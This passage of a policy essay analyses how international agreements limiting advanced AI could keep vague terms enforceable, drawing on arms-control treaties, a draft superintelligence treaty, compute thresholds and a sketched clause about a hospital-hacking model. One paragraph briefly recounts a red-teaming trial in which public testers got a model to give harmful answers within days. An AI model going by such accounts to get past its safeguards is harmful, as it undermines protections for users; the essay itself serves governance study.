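Drafters add precursors because a ban that applied only once a system surpassed humanity might come too late to enforce. They therefore have to pick traits that appear earlier, and the earlier a trait appears, the more likely an existing system already has it. The libertarian magazine Reason made this its main criticism in a November article headlined "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI".

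The strength of this criticism depends on whether a system must have all the listed traits or only one. China's list of traits for "unacceptable" weapons raises the same question. The definition also needs to set a level for each trait. "Can write software" describes every leading model, while "can do a year of an AI researcher's work unaided" describes far fewer, though testers would need a way to check it.

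The bill's defenders could reply that it covers today's leading systems on purpose, since it would pause advanced development anyway. That answers the criticism of the drafting but not the objection to the policy. It also would not help a company whose modest system happens to have a listed trait.

In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. This is a better target because it names the process that supporters of the ban fear most, but its boundary is also vague. Developers already use models to write much of the code for their successors, while people choose the experiments and approve the results, so a ban would have to specify how much of that work people must keep. OpenAI's framework tries to draw a similar line by treating a model as High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much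 as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A company might be able to judge that about its own staff, but an inspector from another country would find it much harder.

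## How an AI agreement could leave terms open without losing its force

Drafters of a ban on self-improving AI, or of almost any other AI rule, cannot avoid open terms, but they can choose the institutions around them. An open term has force if a government that plainly breaks the rule cannot credibly claim to have kept it. The treaty cases suggest that a term keeps this force under four conditions:

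- The parties agree on the central cases.
- Some body can settle doubtful cases without unanimity.
- The parties can observe each other's conduct.
- New cases arrive no faster than that body decides them.

### The four conditions

If the parties agree on the central cases, they have something to apply from the first day. Suppose Northland and Southland, now the two leading states in AI, promise to control "dangerous" models. If both have in mind a model that can guide a novice through making nerve gas, and neither means a spam filter, they can argue about hacking tools for years without weakening the rule on nerve gas. But if Northland means models that threaten lives and Southland means models that threaten its government, they have in effect agreed to different rules. Agreement on the obvious cases also limits the excuses of an accused government. Syria had to deny the facts of the chlorine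 attacks because nobody would have believed that they were lawful.

Unclear cases arise after a treaty is signed, and under a consensus rule a state that benefits from the ambiguity can block its resolution. The Chemical Weapons Convention's parties could settle their dispute over aerosolised anaesthetics because they could vote, although Russia complained that the decision contradicted the treaty. Majority votes therefore work best for applying a rule to particular cases, with changes to the rule itself left to formal amendment.

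Other states can object only to conduct they can see. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme while bound by a purpose test much like the one for chemical weapons, but no inspector could visit. Monitoring need not be complete, though, since chemical inspections are useful against armies even if they would miss an individual poisoner.

Suppose the body that rules on doubtful models takes them one at a time and spends 30 days on each, so that it decides about 12 a year. If 20 doubtful models appear each year, its backlog grows by 8 cases a year. After three years, a new case waits behind 24 others, or about two years, by which time the developer has probably replaced the model. Delay does less harm if the rule already covers doubtful models until the body decides, as the purpose test covered the Novichok agents before the parties listed them.

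| Open term | Central cases agreed | Majority can settle doubts | Conduct visible | Pace manageable | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chemical weapon" (purpose test) | Yes | Yes | Armies yes, poisoners rarely | Yes | Covered chlorine attacks and unlisted nerve agents |
| "Method of warfare" (tear gas) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Meaning held, but Ukraine counts about 14,000 breaches |
| "Law enforcement" (chemicals) | Partly | Yes, but not until 2021 | Partly | Yes | Critics had no agreed rule to cite after the Moscow siege |
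| Biological weapons purpose test | Yes | In theory | No | Yes | Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| ABM Treaty, "currently consisting of" | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Congress held the government to the narrow reading |
| Test ban, "nuclear explosion" | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No nuclear power defends small tests as lawful |
| Ottawa treaty, "designed" | Yes | Only by amendment | Partly | Yes | Parties disagree about tilt rods |
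| Oslo treaty, "assist" | Partly | Only by amendment | Partly | Yes | Parties disagree about helping allies |
| Geneva description of autonomous weapons | Mostly | No | No | Doubtful | No binding rule yet |

These are judgements about nine hand-picked terms, so they can suggest a pattern but not prove one. A majority body seems to be replaceable. Senators with a public record filled that role for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the nuclear powers' own statements filled it for the test ban. The four conditions protect a rule's meaning, but they do not make anyone obey it. "Method of warfare" meets all four, and nobody argues that gassing a trench is lawful, yet by Ukraine's account Russian troops have done it thousands of times.

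### Interests and verification as the rival explanation

On a rival view, states keep the limits that they can verify and that suit them, and the wording matters little. Rivals could both save money by limiting their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) blame the side effects of monitoring. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned. For many weapons, no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

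Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors because its leaders believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow them. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

Their model gives an exact condition for a deal that relies on spies and satellites without inspectors. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

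δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. In each period, a secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and G is the gain from succeeding instead of being punished. On the left-hand side, S is the largest reward the other party can offer for compliance, and τ is the probability that it detects an attempt. The discount factor δ measures how much both parties care about the next period.

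Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.1. The right side is 0.98 and the left side is 0.36 + 1.44τ, so the deal holds if Northland would detect at least about 43 per cent of Southland's attempts. Coe and Vaynman leave wording out of the model, but it is easy to add. If Northland detects 60 per cent of attempts and punishes all of those, the deal holds. But if half of the attempts it detects fall under an open term that Southland can read its own way, and Northland does not punish arguable breaches, then it punishes only 30 per cent of attempts and the deal fails.

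Two of the treaty cases also suggest that visibility does not explain everything. People around the world watched the Moscow theatre siege, and Slovenia openly acknowledged its tilt-rod mines, but other governments did not agree on whether the conduct in either case was a breach.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that most treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly obey treaties without any threat of punishment, and who blamed many of the lapses on ambiguous wording. The paper compares such a record to that of a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. It calls a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

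Deep treaties need enforcement. In one model of two states that cut tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts deepen.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 suggests that ambiguity is often a minor problem. It left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it unclear what Japan could build on its Pacific islands. But its limits on ships were exact, and states broke those too. The treaty allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two American carriers came closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced. Precise figures made these violations easier to describe, but nobody punished them.

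Wording, then, cannot give governments a motive to comply. But it matters more for AI, because a serious AI agreement would be deep. A government might have to stop its own companies from building models worth billions, which would make an arguable breach tempting. Enforcement also requires some agreement on what the other side has done wrong. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that treaties can survive cheating if they provide ways to deal with it, such as the joint commissions that worked through American and Soviet complaints, or the sanctions on Iran that other parties could restore without leaving the 2015 nuclear deal.

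### Where AI differs from weapons

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two differ, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The paper reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and lists the main objections to the analogy: AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, experts disagree about the risks, and it changes quickly. Critics think AI is too different for any of these arms control lessons to carry over. Hatz's argument is fair, though the review covered only works that took the comparison seriously, so it was likely to find some value in it.

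Several of these objections apply less to the comparison with chemical weapons, since chlorine is also general-purpose and made by private firms. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that almost all technology has civilian and military uses, so states always have to curb the military uses without losing the civilian ones. The harder question for open terms is which features of AI weaken the four conditions.

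Rapid AI progress weakens the last of them most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a compute threshold would have become about six times too high in the 20 months that diplomats spent on listing the Novichok agents. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored because they would need about two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP. After two years of such progress, the same ability would need a ninth of the compute, and the 16 chips would finish in about 81 days.

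Private development may be less of an obstacle to an AI agreement than critics suggest. The Chemical Weapons Convention already reaches private factories through national laws, and the AI industry has fewer key people than the chemical industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, few enough for inspectors to interview a good share of them. But companies know far more about their models than governments do, so a body that rules on borderline models would depend on the companies for evidence.

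The small number of leading states helps with the central cases, because two governments can compare lists more easily than 128 can. But it makes majority voting difficult, because a majority of two states requires both to agree. Downs and colleagues describe a way around this in trade law. Under the old rules, either side of a dispute could block the judgment. The World Trade Organization instead adopts a panel's report automatically unless all the members, including the winner, agree to reject it. But members can still obstruct the system by blocking appointments. The organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges.

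The most serious difference from chemical weapons is that software is easy to copy, so a government can't recall a published model the way it can destroy its gas shells. Restoring sanctions on a country that has published a dangerous model would punish it without undoing the harm. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect companies to publish highly capable models if present policies continue. A ruling on a model whose status under the agreement is unclear is therefore worth little unless it comes before release.

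Copying also affects what states can observe. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, since a warship is large and has no civilian counterpart. Training a frontier model is more like building a warship, because it takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of power. The finished model can be copied, which makes it more like a cyber weapon. States can therefore observe training much more easily than use, at least while training still needs so many chips.

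### Two proposals and what they leave open

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its compute limits as proof of an attempt to build superintelligence. This is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treats the quantity of a chemical only as evidence of its purpose.

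The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Existing models could not receive more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Developers would have to count every operation, even those done in less precise arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities than compute, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The drawback is that the ban covers some fairly ordinary models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would prohibit repeating its training.

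The draft's technical body could keep up with new cases. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Suppose an American company finds a way to train models with much less compute, and the director-general lowers the limit to 3 × 10^23. If Washington vetoes the change, the limit returns to 10^24 after 30 days. Scher and colleagues defend the vetoes as realistic because neither government would join without them, but the vetoes would let the state with the most to gain from a loophole keep it open.

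The vaguest part of the draft is its ban on research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence. Medical and other specialised research is exempt, but a better way to clean data for a medical model may also improve a general one. A division of the technical body would answer researchers' questions about the boundary, which is a sensible way to handle an open term. More alarmingly, another article would let a party sabotage or even bomb another state's facilities on "credible evidence" of certain violations, including forbidden research. The draft makes this a last resort, with sanctions and appeals to the Security Council normally coming first. But the council would review an attack only after it had begun, so a dispute over the meaning of "materially" could lead to an airstrike.

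Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar limit on compute and asks when the parties should lift it. The paper surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none specifies criteria for ending it altogether. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is unrelated to safety. A safety test is more accurate, but passing one doesn't guarantee safety. In one trial that Finke recounts, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

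Finke therefore recommends leaving the definition of safety open for now. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This resembles the ozone treaty of 1985, whose parties committed themselves to research before they agreed on cuts, but Finke's limits would apply from the start. The weakness is that if the parties also fail to agree on an extension, the limits presumably lapse, so a government that wants to race ahead only has to keep refusing to agree.

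The two proposals set different rules for withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest builder of a frontier data centre took about that long and the parties would need time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. A state is more likely to accept an open term if it can leave when a ruling goes against it, but an easy exit also lets it threaten to leave before every ruling.

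### An illustrative clause

The following clause is a sketch of how drafters might combine these devices. Northland and Southland are the leading states, and about thirty others have joined.

1. No party shall allow anyone in its jurisdiction to release a covered model before the Board has approved its safeguards.
2. A covered model is any AI model that can give serious help in killing many people or disabling essential networks. A model is exempt if its developer intends it for a peaceful or protective purpose, and its abilities, security and users fit that purpose.
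3. The Board shall presume that a model can give such help if it exceeds a figure in the Annex. The figures are 10^25 FLOP of training compute and 25 of the 50 simulated networks in the Board's hacking test. A model below both figures may still be a covered model.
4. The Board has nine members: two from Northland, two from Southland and five whom the other parties elect. By six votes, it may decide a doubtful case or change the Annex. It shall decide each case within 30 days, and the model counts as covered until then.
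5. The compute figure expires after twelve months. Until the Board sets another, a third of the old figure applies. The whole clause expires after five years unless two-thirds of the parties renew it.

Suppose a Northland company builds a model that finds flaws in hospital software. The company trained it with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, partly by distilling a larger model, and it breaks into 23 of the 50 networks. Both numbers are below the Annex figures, so the presumption does not apply. Southland asks for a ruling anyway.

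The Board first considers what the model can do. A model that can break into 23 hospital-like networks can obviously give an attacker serious help, even if it falls just short of the Annex figure. The Board then considers the exemption. The model's purpose is protective, and a tool for defenders has to find flaws. But this one also carries out complete attacks without asking, and the company plans to sell it to anyone with a credit card. The Board decides by seven votes to two, with Northland's members against, that the model's abilities and users do not fit that purpose.

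The company can now ask the Board to approve its safeguards, or it can change the product so that the exemption applies. If it sells only to hospital security teams, blocks attacks on networks that the customer does not own, and protects the model against theft, the Board can exempt the product within another 30 days. If the agreement had relied only on a compute threshold, the company could have released the first version without telling anyone.

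The voting numbers are chosen so that Northland and Southland can block a ruling together but not alone. If both of Northland's members object, the seven others can still pass it. If Southland's members object too, only five remain and the ruling fails. This protects the two leading states from a majority with no frontier models of its own, but neither can protect its own companies by itself.

If the Board cannot agree on a new compute figure, the existing one falls after a year to 3.3 × 10^24, and the hospital model would then be above it. The fall roughly matches the threefold annual gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues use. If efficiency improved more slowly, the figure would gradually cover harmless models, and after four years without agreement it would be about 1.2 × 10^23. But governments that wanted a higher figure would have to negotiate for it, whereas under a fixed threshold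 they could wait.

A leading state might refuse to join a body that can outvote it, as Scher and colleagues expect. But the United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows decisions by two-thirds vote, and Russia stayed in after losing the 2018 vote on identifying attackers. Each Board ruling would concern a single model, and the clause would expire after five years. These limits may be enough to persuade a government worried about its rival's models, but probably not one that expects to win the race.

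Northland would also worry that Southland's members might learn how the model works. The Board could test it on the company's own computers and tell the parties only the result, much as the draft by Scher and colleagues gives other governments a summary of test results but no access to the model. Some secrets would still leak, so Coe and Vaynman's problem would remain on a smaller scale.

Even after the hospital ruling, "serious help" remains mostly vague. The Board would have to publish its reasons so that a company planning next year's model could learn from this year's ruling.
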